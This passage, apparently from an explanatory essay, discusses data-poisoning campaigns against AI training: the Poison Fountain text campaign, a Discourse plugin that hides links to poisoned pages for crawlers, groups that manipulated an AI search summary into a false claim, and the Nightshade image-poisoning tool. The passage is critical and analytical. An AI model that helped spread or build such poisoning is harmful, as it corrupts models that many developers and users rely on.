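Other people have spread the material further. *Discourse Poison Fountain* is a plugin for the forum software Discourse that adds hidden links to pages of poisoned text. By default, it takes the text from the campaign and marks the pages as off limits to crawlers, so the poison mainly reaches crawlers that ignore this restriction. An archive made by a crawler that follows it would not include these pages, so the 14 archived documents probably understate how much of the material is online.

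In AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), Talisa Gray reports that a Reddit group devoted to data poisoning had gained 46,000 followers since January. She writes that such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies, though this is evidence about live search rather than about a trained model.

If a campaign did succeed, it might hurt others more than the companies it opposes. TechRadar warns that making AI systems less reliable could damage far more than the latest chatbot. The damage would also fall mainly on developers with weak filters, because filters differ widely in how much of Poison Fountain's text they let through. Those developers are more likely to be small teams than large companies.

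Marcin Wilkowski, who writes about digital humanities, doubts the political case as well. In *AI poisoning* (2026), he accepts that people can often manipulate models, but finds it hard to see this as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made content online.

### Nightshade, a poisoning tool made for artists

In January 2024, computer scientists at the University of Chicago publicly released Nightshade, a data poisoning tool. It makes subtle changes to a picture that are meant to disrupt image generators trained on it. Landymore describes such software as a way for artists to ward off AI systems that copy their work.

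In most poisoning studies, the attack is a by-product, and researchers can withhold it without losing the finding. Nightshade, however, would have been useless to artists if its makers had not released it. Unlike a backdoor, which an attacker wants nobody to look for, Nightshade could also work partly through publicity, because developers who know that some pictures online are poisoned may decide that taking them without permission isn't worth the risk.

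Nightshade also differs from Poison Fountain in what its users put online. An artist using Nightshade alters a picture that they own and would have published anyway, and a developer can avoid the poison by not training on the picture. Poison Fountain produces text only to damage the models that train on it.

The artist still can't choose who receives the altered picture. If a dataset is distributed as a list of web addresses that includes the picture's, a student who uses the list for a class project gets the same file as a company that sells an image generator. The list doesn't record the artist's objections, and the student may never learn that the picture was poisoned.
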